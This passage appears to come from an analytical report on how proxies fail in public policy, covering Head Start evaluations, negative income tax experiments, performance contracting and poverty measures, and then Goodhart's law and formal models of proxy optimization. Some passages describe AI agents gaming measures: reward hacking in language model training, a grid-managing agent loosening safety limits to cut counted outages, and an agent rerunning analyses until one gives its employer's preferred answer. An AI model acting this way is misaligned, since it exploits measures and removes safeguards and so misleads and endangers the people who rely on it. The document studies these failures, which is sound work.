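Campbell also noticed that the error changes direction when a program attracts people who already have advantages. Children of better-educated parents watched more *Sesame Street*, the educational television program, so the same methods would tend to overstate its benefits. Suppose a preschool for the neediest children and a program that mainly reaches better-off ones both raise scores by 2 points. With the averages and reliability of the earlier example, an evaluation would show the preschool lowering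 scores by 1 point and the other program raising them by 5. An AI agent that moved money toward programs that had scored well in past evaluations would shift it from the neediest children to better-off ones, even though the two programs were equally good. The agent would also become more certain as evaluations accumulated, unless they included experiments or good records of who had entered each program and why.

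### What became of the children

Later studies support one part of the 1969 verdict, that Head Start's benefits fade. Bridgman (1985), in *Head Start’s Benefits Are Short-Lived, A Three-Year Federal Study Concludes*, reports on a review that combined the results of many earlier studies and found a strong immediate effect that then diminished. But many of those studies had the same weakness as the Westinghouse study. GAO (1997) found the research as a whole inadequate for judging the national program, partly because comparison groups were poorly matched and hardly anyone had studied children's health or nutrition.

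In 1998, Congress ordered a randomized experiment, which became the *Head Start Impact Study*. Researchers used a lottery to assign places among nearly 5,000 three- and four-year-olds who had applied to centers with too few places. Need played no part in the lottery, so the groups began with the same expected ability and the regression artifact could not arise. The Head Start children were ahead at the end of their preschool year, but their advantage had almost disappeared by the end of first grade. In *Head Start Earns an F*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Lips and Muhlhausen (2010) used this result to argue that Congress should reconsider spending more than $9 billion a year on the program.

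The lottery assigned children to groups, but it could not control what the losing families did next. *The Head Start Advantage* (2017), from the Head Start centers' own association, NHSA, emphasizes that about a third of the comparison children went to another preschool. The experiment therefore measured the value of being offered Head Start when other preschools were available, which is less than the value of attending preschool instead of staying at home. In *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes* (2016), Patrick Kline and Christopher Walters found substantial early gains for children who would otherwise have stayed at home, but little or no gain for those who would have gone to another preschool. Many of the other preschools were also publicly funded, so a child who moved from one of them to Head Start saved the government money elsewhere. These savings make Head Start a better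 investment than the raw results suggest, but the early gains had still faded by first grade.

Long-run studies have measured adult outcomes as well as test scores. David Deming's *Early Childhood Intervention and Life-Cycle Skill Development* (2009) compared siblings when one had attended Head Start and another had not. The test-score gains had mostly faded, but those who attended did better as young adults on an index that included finishing high school, avoiding crime and being in good health. The difference was moderate, about 0.23 standard deviations. Comparing siblings removes differences between families, but parents may have had reasons for sending one child and not the other, which could bias the comparison.

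Head Start reached different counties in different years between 1965 and 1980. In *Prep School for Poor Kids* (2021), Martha Bailey, Shuqiao Sun and Brenden Timpe used this variation to compare people in each county who were young enough to attend when the program arrived with people who had just started school. They estimated that attending added about 0.65 years of schooling and raised the rate of college completion by 39 percent. Many of the participants entered the program during the period the Westinghouse researchers had studied.

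Other long-run evidence is unfavorable. In *Elusive Longer-Run Impacts of Head Start* (2020), Remy Pages, Dylan Lukes, Drew Bailey and Greg Duncan repeated Deming's analysis. They followed the same people for longer and found no clear effect on earnings. When they applied his method to children born later, most of the estimated effects were negative. The estimates for all the children together were generally close to zero.

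These findings could all be correct. A child who missed Head Start in 1966 probably stayed at home in a poorer household, with a less educated mother, than a child who missed it in 1996, so the early program had more room to help. The favorable studies may also not have fully removed the influence of other changes at the time. The children in the Impact Study's lottery are now in their late twenties, and following them into adulthood would be a much better test of the modern program. The best available estimate of long-run benefits for the children of the 1960s is large, but it took half a century to obtain. Anyone who had adjusted the budget each year according to second-grade test scores, as a fast learning system might, would have cut the program long before those children reached college age.

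### A finding about divorce

Random assignment was already in use by the late 1960s, in what Campbell considered the leading example of a good social experiment. The OEO wanted to know what would happen if the government guaranteed every family a minimum income through a negative income tax, which pays families below a certain income instead of taxing them. The main worry was that people would stop working.

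In New Jersey, about 600 families headed by a working man received payments for three years under one of eight plans, which differed in the size of the guarantee and in how quickly payments fell as the family earned more. Another 600 families received no payments and answered the same quarterly interviews. The experiment cost about $8 million, including $5 million for research. Before it was half finished, the government began three more, one in rural North Carolina and Iowa, one in Gary, Indiana, and one in Seattle and Denver. The four experiments together cost about $65 million.

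People did work less, but few men stopped working. Wives and single mothers generally reduced their hours by more than husbands did. These reductions may be overstated, because families who reported lower earnings received larger payments and so had a reason to underreport. In 1981, David Greenberg, Robert Moffitt and John Friedmann compared the Gary families' answers with other records and found that underreporting had made the drop in work look larger than it was.

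The largest experiment, in Seattle and Denver, produced a more damaging result. In the late 1970s Michael Hannan, Nancy Tuma and Lyle Groeneveld reported that Black and white couples eligible for payments broke up considerably more often than couples in the comparison group. A guaranteed income might let a wife afford to leave, although it might also hold a marriage together by easing money troubles. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had helped design Nixon's guaranteed income proposal, concluded that he had been wrong about the idea, and its opponents gained a powerful argument.

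In the original results, breakups rose most under the less generous plans and changed little under the most generous ones, which is hard to explain if money was giving wives the means to leave. Glen Cain and Douglas Wissoker returned to the data in 1990 in *A Reanalysis of Marital Stability in the Seattle-Denver Income-Maintenance Experiment*. Some families had been offered job counseling and subsidized training as well as payments, and the original analysis had not sufficiently separated the two treatments. It also included couples without children, who were less relevant to a policy meant for families. When Cain and Wissoker focused on how the payments alone affected couples with children, they found no convincing increase in breakups. Hannan and Tuma defended their result in the same journal, and the disagreement was never fully resolved.

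A lottery decided which families received payments, so neither side could attribute the difference in breakups to payments having gone to the neediest families. They disagreed about choices that researchers make after the lottery, such as which treatments to combine, which couples to count and how to treat families who left the study. An AI agent that can run thousands of versions of an analysis in an afternoon could show how much a finding depends on these choices, but it could also find the version that gives the answer its employer wants. Even an undisputed estimate would not have shown whether the extra breakups were bad, because it would count a woman who could at last afford to leave a violent husband the same way as a family that the money had pulled apart.

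### Paying for test scores

Under performance contracting, a school district pays a private firm according to how much its students learn. The measure used to evaluate the program was also the firm's target, so this case is closer to optimization than the others. Hall and Stucker (1971), in *Performance Contracting in Education*, found that nearly 100 school districts had tried performance contracting, and a poll cited by Time magazine suggested that two-thirds of school-board members were interested.

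Much of the enthusiasm came from Texarkana, Arkansas, where in the fall of 1969 a firm began teaching children at risk of dropping out. The firm would be paid only for achievement gains beyond a guaranteed minimum of one grade level. Early reports were excellent, but then an outside evaluator discovered that the firm had been teaching the answers to questions on the final test. According to Campbell, the contractors replied that they had done what they promised, because everyone had agreed to define the goal as a higher score on that test. Campbell considered this a very clear illustration of his law.

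The early reports helped persuade the OEO to run its own trial in the 1970–71 school year. The cheating happened in the separate Texarkana project, which the department of health and education had mostly funded. In the OEO's trial, six firms taught reading and mathematics to low-achieving children in 18 districts. The trial involved about 27,000 students, including those in comparison groups, and cost about $6 million. According to GAO's *Evaluation of the Office of Economic Opportunity’s Performance Contracting Experiment* (1973), up to three-quarters of a firm's fee depended on the difference between students' test scores at the start and end of the year, and the rest on five shorter tests in between.

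One firm guaranteed that older students would gain 1.5 grade levels in a year. It received $82.50 for each student who gained that much in a subject, and $15 for every further tenth of a grade level.

| Gain in reading | Gain in mathematics | Payment to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | $0 |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | $82.50 |
| 2.0 | 1.8 | $285 |

A student who had fallen far behind and then gained a full year of reading in one year would have done well by most standards, but earned the firm nothing. Raising that student's gain from 0.4 to 1.4 was also worth nothing, while raising another's from 1.4 to 1.5 was worth $82.50. The sensible business strategy was to concentrate on students likely to finish near or above the guarantee and neglect those struggling most.

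In June 1972 the OEO announced that the firms had not done significantly better than ordinary schools. Average gains differed by no more than about two-tenths of a grade level in any grade. GAO replied that the trial had been too flawed to answer the question. The OEO had meant to choose schools at random, but it gave the firms the weakest schools in each district and then looked for similar ones to compare them with. The comparison students were ahead in 119 of 212 comparisons of starting scores, and the firms' students were ahead in only 18. By eighth grade the average difference in reading was 0.8 of a grade level. Students who start behind usually gain more slowly, so the unequal start biased the results against the firms.

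GAO also found that some comparison classes lasted more than twice as long as the firms' classes. The OEO checked the firms' materials to prevent another Texarkana, but nobody checked whether teachers in the comparison schools were preparing their students for the test. The firms had earned an average of 33 percent of the maximum payment based on their students' scores, but the OEO then added about $845,000 for lost teaching time and made other adjustments. The final payments to the three firms that had settled by early 1973 had little relationship to how much their students had learned.

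The OEO's conclusion may still have been right. Garfinkel and Gramlich (1973), in *A Statistical Analysis of the OEO Experiment in Educational Performance Contracting*, used methods designed to deal with the unequal groups and unreliable starting scores, and found that the firms could not have produced any great improvement. An earlier version of their paper came from the OEO, so this was not a fully independent check. But the firms had promised very large gains, and a moderate bias would not have hidden those. The tests may also have missed benefits that the firms would not have been paid for. Carpenter (1971), in *An Evaluation of Performance Contracting for HEW*, a RAND review of eight programs, reported that students in the firms' classes seemed more self-reliant and more interested in learning than students in regular classes.

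School districts have recently returned to the idea, especially for tutoring and educational software. FutureEd reports that districts in more than 20 states are trying such contracts, and that Michigan requires them for schools that want a share of a $50 million fund for online or virtual tutoring. WestEd, a nonprofit research organization, has completed the first independent evaluation, which covered eight districts. According to the Center for Outcomes Based Contracting's *Proof Points* (2026), WestEd found gains in three of the four programs it analyzed rigorously. But the center had also coached the districts, and the evaluation could not separate the effect of the coaching from that of the contracts.

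### Whether poverty fell

In 1988 President Reagan said that the government had declared war on poverty "and poverty won." Thirty years later President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers declared the same war "largely over and a success". Both administrations wanted to change welfare programs. Reagan's remark fits the official poverty rate, which had stopped falling in the 1970s, while the council used a measure of what poor families consume.

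The official poverty measure dates from the 1960s. Mollie Orshansky, an economist at the Social Security Administration, multiplied the cost of a minimal diet by three, because families then spent about a third of their income on food. The government has since raised the poverty line only to keep up with prices. It compares the line with a family's cash income before taxes, which leaves out food stamps, housing aid, Medicaid and tax credits. These became some of the largest antipoverty programs, so the official rate misses most of their direct benefit to poor families.

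In *Evaluating the Success of the War on Poverty since 1963 Using an Absolute Full-Income Poverty Measure* (2024), Richard Burkhauser, Kevin Corinth, James Elwell and Jeff Larrimore tried to judge the war by Johnson's own standard. They accounted for taxes, noncash benefits and the value of health insurance when measuring income. They set the poverty line so that 19.5 percent of Americans were poor in 1963, matching the official rate, and then raised that line only for inflation. By 2019 the official rate had fallen to 10.5 percent, while theirs had fallen to 1.6 percent.

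Two of their choices are controversial. One is to count health insurance as income. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences had advised against this in 1995, because a sick family may receive a great deal of expensive care and still be unable to pay the rent. The other is to keep the living standard of 1963, when many poor homes lacked complete plumbing. Christopher Wimer, Liana Fox and colleagues (2016), in *Progress on Poverty?*, used a line based on what families spent on necessities around 2012 and applied it to earlier years. They counted taxes and noncash benefits but not health insurance. By their measure poverty fell from about 26 percent in 1967 to 16 percent in 2012, and nearly all of the improvement came from government programs. An invented family shows how much depends on these choices:

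| What counts as income | Family's income | Poverty line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings only | $22,000 | $26,000 | Poor |
| Earnings, tax credits and food aid | $31,000 | $26,000 | Not poor |
| The same, with a line for today's living standards | $31,000 | $33,000 | Poor |
| The same, plus health insurance | $40,000 | $33,000 | Not poor |

The family is the same in every row. Better data could correct its reported earnings or improve the estimate of what its insurance is worth, but people would still have to decide how low a family's standard of living must be for it to count as poor.

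Burkhauser and his coauthors do not claim complete success. They found that poverty had fallen only modestly when they let the poverty line rise with the income of the typical household, and that the share of working-age adults who got less than half of their income from work and other private sources had more than doubled. Johnson said in 1964 that he wanted to cure and prevent poverty as well as relieve its symptoms. By that standard, the poverty of a family that is above the line only because of food stamps has not been cured. Others would answer that the family has more to eat, which was the purpose of food stamps.

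## How does optimizing a proxy make the real outcome worse?

A poor measure does little harm until someone acts on it. Three papers from the mid-1970s explain why acting on a number can change what the number means.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

Charles Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England when he wrote *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975). The Bank had found a stable statistical relationship between interest rates, incomes, and the amount of money people held, and hoped to control the growth of money by setting interest rates. After a banking reform in 1971, money grew much faster than this relationship predicted. Goodhart remarked that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes."

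The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came two decades later. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, while Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace it to Keith Hoskin and say that Strathern popularized it. Goodhart described a relationship between quantities that broke when a central bank relied on it, while the later version describes a single number losing its meaning. Neither version implies that the outcome itself gets worse. For example, a school may teach children as well as ever even if its test scores no longer reflect what they know.

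Campbell's law goes further, because it covers damage to the activity as well as to the indicator. Campbell's 1976 paper gives examples of both. Police in Washington, under pressure to reduce crime, had apparently begun to value more stolen goods at less than $50, which kept the thefts out of the serious category. This distorted the crime statistics but didn't create more victims. Campbell thought the body counts in Vietnam did worse damage, because they gave the army the new goal of having bodies to count.

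Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) is about models more than measures. Economists were estimating equations from past behavior and using them to compare new policies. Lucas objected that people had chosen their past behavior in light of the old policy and would choose differently under another one. One of his examples was the tradeoff between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that, in percent,

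inflation = expected inflation + (5 − unemployment)

While people expect 2 percent inflation, unemployment will be 5 percent in years with 2 percent inflation and 3 percent in years with 4 percent inflation. A government that concludes from these records that it can choose either combination may accept 4 percent inflation to keep unemployment at 3 percent. But once people come to expect 4 percent inflation, unemployment returns to 5 percent while inflation remains at 4 percent.

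People in this example have learned what the government is doing, but they aren't gaming a measure. Lucas wanted economists to model how people make decisions instead of projecting from their past behavior. He was asking for better analysis, and a more capable analyst could provide at least part of it.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant separated four mechanisms that people had been calling Goodhart's law. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), their scheme distinguishes harmless drift in a proxy from optimization that exploits the gap between the proxy and the goal.

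The *regressional* variant comes from ordinary error. Let the proxy be M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. The option with the highest M probably has a good G, but it probably also has a lucky ξ. If G and ξ are independent and follow bell curves with variances *a* and *b*, then, measuring everything from the average,

expected G = M × a/(a + b)

With *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, a program that scores 10 points above average is probably about 8 points better than average. The same arithmetic explains the regression artifact in the Head Start evaluations. An official who picks this program because it scored highest can expect it to fall about 2 points short of its score, but it is still the best available bet if all the scores are equally reliable.

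In the *extremal* variant, the proxy works within the range people have observed and fails outside it. Suppose a health department finds that clinics with 15-minute appointments treat patients as well as clinics with 30-minute ones, and see twice as many. An optimizer that maximizes the number of patients may set appointments at three minutes, although the records contain nothing about visits that short. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in language model training. Early in training, high scores correspond to real quality. Strong optimization then pushes the model toward kinds of answers that were rare in the data used to build the scoring system, and whose scores depend mostly on superficial features.

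In the *causal* variant, someone changes the proxy directly without changing what made it informative. The Hamlet Evaluation System graded hamlets partly on whether local officials slept there at night, because they generally did so only where it was safe. Ordering officials to sleep in a dangerous hamlet would have improved its grade without making it safer, and might have gotten them killed.

The *adversarial* variant requires a second party with aims of its own. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* opens with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared the plague paid a reward for every dead rat. The historian Michael Vann found that some residents responded by breeding rats. Campbell's law also falls under this variant, as does the case of the Texarkana contractor who taught children the answers to the test.

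Greater capability affects the four kinds of failure differently. Better data reduces regressional error, and an experiment can expose a causal mistake. But a stronger optimizer searches further from familiar policies, which makes extremal failures more likely. People who game a measure, as the rat breeders did, can also study whatever measure replaces it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that a correlation in past data is weak evidence for a proxy, and that designers have to test a proxy under the same pressures it will face in use. It also warns against concluding that every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger optimization always makes things worse.

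### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can alter the outcome even if nobody tries to manipulate it. Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the standard mathematical treatment in *Performative Prediction* (2020). One of their motivating examples is a bank that charges more interest to borrowers it expects to default, which makes default more likely. With invented numbers, in percent:

actual default rate = 4 + 0.5 × forecast

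The bank first forecasts a default rate of 4 percent and observes 6. It updates the forecast to 6 and observes 7, then updates to 7 and observes 7.5. The forecasts approach 8. At 8 the forecast is correct, so the bank sees no reason to change it, although half of the defaults happen only because of the forecast. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable. They proved that repeated updating reaches a stable point if people respond weakly enough to the forecast and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. If each point of the forecast added 1.2 points to the default rate instead of 0.5, each update would push defaults higher.

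The forecast becomes more accurate as the bank does more harm, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the problem. The bombing of low-graded hamlets followed the same pattern, since each raid helped confirm the grade that had prompted it. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, expect such effects to grow as AI systems gain more influence over the world they predict, but they leave these effects out of their main argument because they consider the research too preliminary.

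### Leaving an outcome out

A proxy can also fail because it ignores something people value. Suppose an agency divides 12 budget units between two services, spending *x* on the first and *y* on the second. The true value of the services is √x + √y, so each additional unit spent on either one adds less value than the last. The agency measures only the first service, so its proxy is √x.

| Spending on x | Spending on y | Proxy | True value |
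|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 2.45 | 4.90 |
| 8 | 4 | 2.83 | 4.83 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.16 | 4.58 |
| 11 | 1 | 3.32 | 4.32 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.46 | 3.46 |

The first unit that the agency moves away from the even split adds 0.20 to the first service and takes 0.21 from the second, so the true value barely falls. The last unit adds 0.15 to the first service and takes 1.00 from the second. By then the proxy has risen by 41 percent and the true value has fallen by 29 percent, although the agency's own figures have improved with every unit moved.

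Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version. In their model, people value several things that all compete for the same resources, and the proxy includes only some of them. If the optimizer settles on a final arrangement, everything the proxy omits will be at its lowest possible level. If an omitted thing were above its minimum, the optimizer could still raise its score by shifting resources from it to something the proxy counts. The proof depends on this competition for resources, so an unmeasured outcome is in much less danger if it improves along with the measured one or takes no resources to maintain.

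Under stronger assumptions, a second theorem shows that true value eventually falls below any given level. At least one thing the proxy omits must be able to fall very far, and pushing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or bad. The budget example doesn't meet these assumptions because spending cannot go below zero, so the loss stops at 1.44.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's third theorem is more encouraging. It shows that optimizing a proxy built from whatever currently yields the most value per unit of resources will raise true value for a while, as long as the optimizer wastes nothing. After that, someone has to change the proxy or stop optimizing. Suppose the agency had begun with only 2 units on the first service and 10 on the second, for a true value of 4.58. An extra unit would do more good in the first service, so maximizing √x would raise true value until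 the split was even.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that the condition behind the second theorem is too strong because it excludes any scale of value that has a worst possible point, although proxies plainly fail on such scales as well. Neth also considers the condition too weak, since it can hold even when, given the starting point, optimizing the proxy leaves people better off than they were. If the agency had been wasting eight of its 12 units and spending two on each service, the true value would have been 2.83. Putting all 12 into the first service would raise that to 3.46.

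Neth's alternative condition, Actual Balance, is easier to apply. It holds if the present situation includes some unmeasured good whose complete loss would leave people worse off, whatever they gained elsewhere. Neth also distinguishes loss relative to the best possible arrangement from loss relative to the status quo. The wasteful agency ends up 1.44 below the best arrangement and 0.64 above where it began. Critics and defenders of systems analysis can end up arguing about different losses, with critics comparing it to what a wise government would have done and defenders comparing it to what the government was doing before.

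### When does more optimization hurt?

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* treats it as a shared finding that the gap between proxy and goal widens as optimization gets stronger. Even if the gap widens, the goal may still be improving. Formal work from 2025 and 2026 gives mixed answers on whether optimizing a proxy makes the real outcome worse, and the answers depend heavily on each model's assumptions.

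Majka and El-Mhamdi model optimization as selecting only options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the average goal among the selected options keeps rising with the threshold. In the earlier example, it would be about 8 points for every 10 points of proxy at any threshold. They call this case benign because the outcome keeps improving, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected options shrinks toward zero.

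Choosing options with high proxy scores can make the real outcome worse when errors are occasionally enormous and the largest ones tend to fall on the worst options. In one example, the average option has a goal value of 1, but those scoring above 20 on the proxy average only about 1/400. Nearly all of these score that high because of error. The example assumes a particular link between goal and error, so it can't show how common such errors are. Policy analysts still have some reason to worry about them, because a ratio of benefits to costs can become huge if someone underestimates a small cost, and a ranking by such ratios will put those mistakes at the top.

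Maier and colleagues go further and argue that harm is the plausible default for general-purpose AI under strong optimization. They reason that nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can check how large the errors get or find in advance the point where optimization turns harmful. This shows that harm is hard to predict more than it shows that harm is likely. They also point out that a proxy for something as complicated as human preferences leaves many things unconstrained, and that the error can grow in any of them. This is a reason for concern, but they have not proved that it makes harm the usual result.

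A proxy can include every outcome and still trade them off wrongly, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026). In their example, an AI agent runs a restaurant with an objective that includes both meals served and customer satisfaction. If the objective gives too much weight to meals, the agent may buy the cheapest ingredients and give up on satisfaction altogether. Their theorem covers unlimited optimization over a bounded range of possibilities. If any arrangement on the efficient frontier, where one thing can improve only if another gets worse, is terrible by people's own standards, then optimizing some proxy that includes every outcome will produce it.

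The theorem proves that such proxies exist but, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge, not how likely they are. The budget example suggests that moderate mistakes in the weights may be tolerable when returns diminish smoothly. If the agency counts both services but gives the first twice its proper weight, it will spend 9.6 units on the first and 2.4 on the second, for a true value of 4.65, only 5 percent below the best. If it gives the first service ten times its proper weight, the true value falls to 3.79. The same mistakes might do far more harm where a small shift in spending could cross a threshold, such as the minimum staff for an emergency room.

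Some errors in a proxy can help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that learn by trial and become more likely to repeat answers that score above their current average. Such a system can get stuck on mediocre answers because it already produces them often and they score well enough to be reinforced. If a proxy wrongly gives those answers a low score, the system can reach better ones faster than it would using the true goal. The proofs assume a simplified model with a single task and exact information about how each adjustment changes the average score, though experiments with language models support some of the practical implications. The benefit depends on gradual learning, so an official who picks once from a fixed list does not get it.

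Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much designers would have to tell a very capable agent to make a fixed goal safe. They imagine an agent that manages an electricity grid and is supposed to reduce outages. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading looks dangerous, so the agent loosens the safety limits, and the number of outages falls while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. Designers can forbid that trick once they have noticed it, but they can't list every other one. Their theorem sets a minimum amount of information:

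information ≥ (1/p) × K

Here *p* is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. *K* grows with the gap between acceptable performance and the performance from optimizing an arbitrary goal.

Marklund and colleagues expect the minimum to be prohibitive, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes, but the figure depends on the inputs. If acceptable performance is 0.5, an arbitrary goal yields 0.01 and *p* is one in a million, the formula gives about 2.3 million bits, less than a third of a megabyte. Their main theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other, whereas people who know that one blackout was bad can infer quite a lot about the next. They argue that the requirement would still be enormous in a second version of the theorem, which allows perfect inference within groups of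 similar outcomes but still none between groups.

They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. Even a proxy that contains little information can beat an uninformed policy if the agent optimizes it by the right limited amount. An example is the agency that starts with 2 units on the first service and stops at 6. The theorem guarantees that a good stopping point exists for some such proxy, but an official would still have to find it, and the proxy's score keeps rising after that point.

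### Problems that nobody can state

All of these models assume that a true goal exists, even if nobody can write it down. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, a design theorist and a city planner at Berkeley, denied this for social policy in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They called social problems "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems of engineering and chess. Their first claim was that wicked problems have no definitive formulation. Poverty might be a shortage of income, for example, and that shortage might come from a weak economy, poor health or a lack of skills. Each explanation implies a remedy, so defining the problem is a large part of solving it, and an analyst can't finish defining it before starting on a solution.

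They also argued that a planner never finishes the problem and stops only when time or money runs out. Solutions, they wrote, are better or worse rather than true or false, and their consequences continue for years, so no test is final. Each attempt changes people's lives, so a city cannot build a freeway just to see how it works.

The first of these claims would hold even for an analyst with perfect data and unlimited skill. Economists could not learn from better records whether to judge poverty by the living standards of 1963 or of today, and someone has to decide that before an optimizer can start. But a legislature or a neighborhood meeting faces the same difficulty, because it also has to act without an agreed definition. Rittel and Webber have therefore given a reason to distrust any final statement of the goal, whoever makes it, but not a reason to prefer unaided judgment to calculation.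 They wanted planning to be an argument in which the participants gradually form a picture of the problem, and analysis can contribute to that.

Their claim about one-shot solutions is weaker. The government tried a guaranteed income on several thousand families before deciding whether to enact one, a kind of trial they thought planners could rarely run. John Alford and Brian Head argued in *Wicked and Less Wicked Problems* (2017) that wickedness is a matter of degree. A wicked problem can also contain a tame one. There is no technical answer to how much fire protection a neighborhood deserves, but planners can measure how long a fire engine takes to drive two miles.

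The sociologist Ida Hoos criticized systems analysis on less philosophical grounds after watching aerospace companies study California's public problems. *A Critique on the Application of Systems Analysis to Social Problems* (Hoos, 1967) describes how the state gave a company six months to explain how to cope with crime. A five-man team might include a "demography specialist" who had, at best, minored in the subject as an undergraduate. Some consulting firms specialized in writing impressive proposals for other firms to submit. The state had no specifications to test a study against, as it did for a rocket, so a company met its contract by delivering a thick report on time. If officials were disappointed, the company said the report was only a first approximation and that another contract would produce better results.

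These complaints are about bad practice. Hoos writes that she does not mean to denigrate all quantitative techniques, and she worries that overselling could discredit systems analysis before anyone had tested it fairly. An AI system could supply the missing knowledge of demography with little effort, but it would not help an official who can't tell a good study from a bad one. Hoos thought laypeople were already too easily impressed, joking that "garbage in, garbage out" had come to mean "Garbage In, Gospel Out".

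She also makes two deeper claims. The first is that a complete model requires analysts to predict every situation that could arise, which they can do for a missile but not for a society. This is true, but it would also rule out most useful models, which are rarely complete. Blackett's group improved the depth charges without a complete model of submarine warfare. The second is that deciding whose cost counts as whose benefit is a matter of interpretation, and that the analyst often makes this decision without anyone noticing. Better technique does not remove the need for interpretation. But an agency can make the analyst state the choice openly, so her objection applies more to hiding value judgments than to optimizing once people have made them.

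### Causes and evidence

The theory of proxies explains only some of the historical failures, those involving omitted outcomes, ignored feedback and strategic responses. It does little to explain good analysis that officials never used, evaluations that compared the wrong groups, or studies that officials used as political cover for decisions they wanted to make anyway.

The table sorts the cases by cause. It rates the evidence that the analysis went wrong separately from the evidence that people ended up worse off because of it, since a faulty analysis may not have changed the result. "Strong" means that direct records, a good natural experiment or several independent sources support the claim. "Weak" means that the claim rests mainly on coincidence or on testimony from people with a stake in the matter, or that nobody has tested it. Some cases appear twice because they had more than one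 cause. The table includes the FAIR plans for comparison, although nobody designed them by optimization. For most of the cases, the evidence of faulty analysis is considerably better than the evidence of harm.

| Case | Cause | Evidence that it happened | Evidence that it did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian PPBS | Analysis not used | Strong | Weak |
| Pentagon studies of enemy losses in Vietnam | Analysis not used | Moderate | Weak |
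| Ranking of health programs | Outcome omitted | Strong | None |
| Body counts as a measure of progress | Outcome omitted | Strong | Moderate |
| Official poverty rate | Outcome omitted | Strong | Weak |
| Bombing guided by hamlet grades | Feedback ignored | Strong | Strong near the rounding cutoffs |
| New York fire-company closings | Feedback ignored | Strong | Weak |
| Inflated body counts | Strategic response | Strong | Moderate |
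| Texarkana teaching contract | Strategic response | Strong | Weak |
| FAIR insurance plans | Strategic response | Strong | Moderate |
| Westinghouse study of Head Start | Faulty evaluation | Moderate | Weak |
| Divorce finding in the income experiments | Faulty evaluation | Disputed | Weak |
| OEO trial of performance contracting | Faulty evaluation | Strong | Weak |
| New York fire-company closings after 1974 | Political cover | Moderate | Weak |

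## Where did the same methods succeed?

Nearly every case in the table above is there because something went wrong, or because people later said it had. Historians, lawyers and journalists have more to write about when a policy goes badly, so the famous cases can't show how often such efforts fail.

Some invented numbers show how large the distortion could be. Suppose 100 cities use a model to reorganize a public service, and the service improves in 80 and gets worse in 20. Six of the failures become famous, and so do two of the successes. Anyone who knows only the famous cases will see six failures out of eight and conclude that such models fail 75 percent of the time, when the true rate is 20 percent. In general,

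odds of failure among famous cases = true odds of failure × (chance that a failure becomes famous ÷ chance that a success does)

In the example, that is 0.25 × (0.30 ÷ 0.025) = 3, or three famous failures for every famous success. If failures were only three times as likely as successes to become famous, instead of twelve times, the same eight famous cases would imply a true failure rate of 50 percent. Nobody knows how much more likely failed policy models are to become famous than successful ones.

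Professional journals have the opposite bias. The New York fire project, the New Haven reorganization and the Boston bus routes described below all competed for the Franz Edelman Award, a prize for applied operations research, and much of what we know about them comes from people who hoped to win it.

*Implementation of Emergency Service Deployment Models in Operating Agencies* (Chaiken 1977) comes closest to counting all cases rather than selected ones. RAND had released six models for deploying police, fire and ambulance services, and for 18 months it tracked who obtained them and how they used them. The number of agencies that acquired each model ranged from zero to 39. More than half of the agencies that acquired a model used it, and for all but one model, nearly all the users changed their operations as a result. This is a good record compared with the estimate in *A Survey of Management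 Science Implementation Problems* that organizations fully implement only about 40 percent of management-science projects, though agencies that sought out a model were probably keener than most. But both figures measure adoption rather than results, so the New York closings would also count as a success.

RAND's fire methods were also used in cities that nobody cites as warnings. RAND's *An Analysis of the Deployment of Fire-Fighting Resources in Wilmington, Delaware* (1974) reports that the study led Wilmington to cut one engine company and plan to replace six firehouses. In Trenton, analysts found a way to improve protection with fewer companies, but the mayor dropped the plan at the last moment because it was an election year. Even in New York, one of the team's programs proved useful on September 11, 2001, when more than 200 fire companies, about half the city's total, went to the World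 Trade Center. Green and Kolesar report that the program, which Kolesar had helped design in the 1970s to relocate companies, helped the chiefs move several dozen of the remaining companies into the areas left uncovered.

### New Haven changes the question

In December 1990, New Haven's chief administrative officer, Douglas Rae, and its fire chief, Earl Geyer, asked Arthur Swersey whether the city could safely close a fire company. Swersey and a colleague, Louis Goldring, ran the firehouse-siting model from New York and recommended closing Engine 9, which would save about $750,000 a year. With Engine 9 closed, the first engine would arrive an average of about 45 seconds later at roughly two serious fires a year.

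Geyer countered by proposing to cut one of the city's four emergency medical units and a special rescue unit, since no neighborhood thought of either as its own. The consultants had left the medical units out of their study. When they examined them, they found that each was busy about 15 percent of the time, while even the busiest fire company was out less than 5 percent. Because the medical technicians had also trained as firefighters, the consultants proposed pairing each medical unit with a fire company in the same firehouse and letting its two technicians fill two of the company's four places. The fire company would be out of service whenever the technicians were on a medical call.

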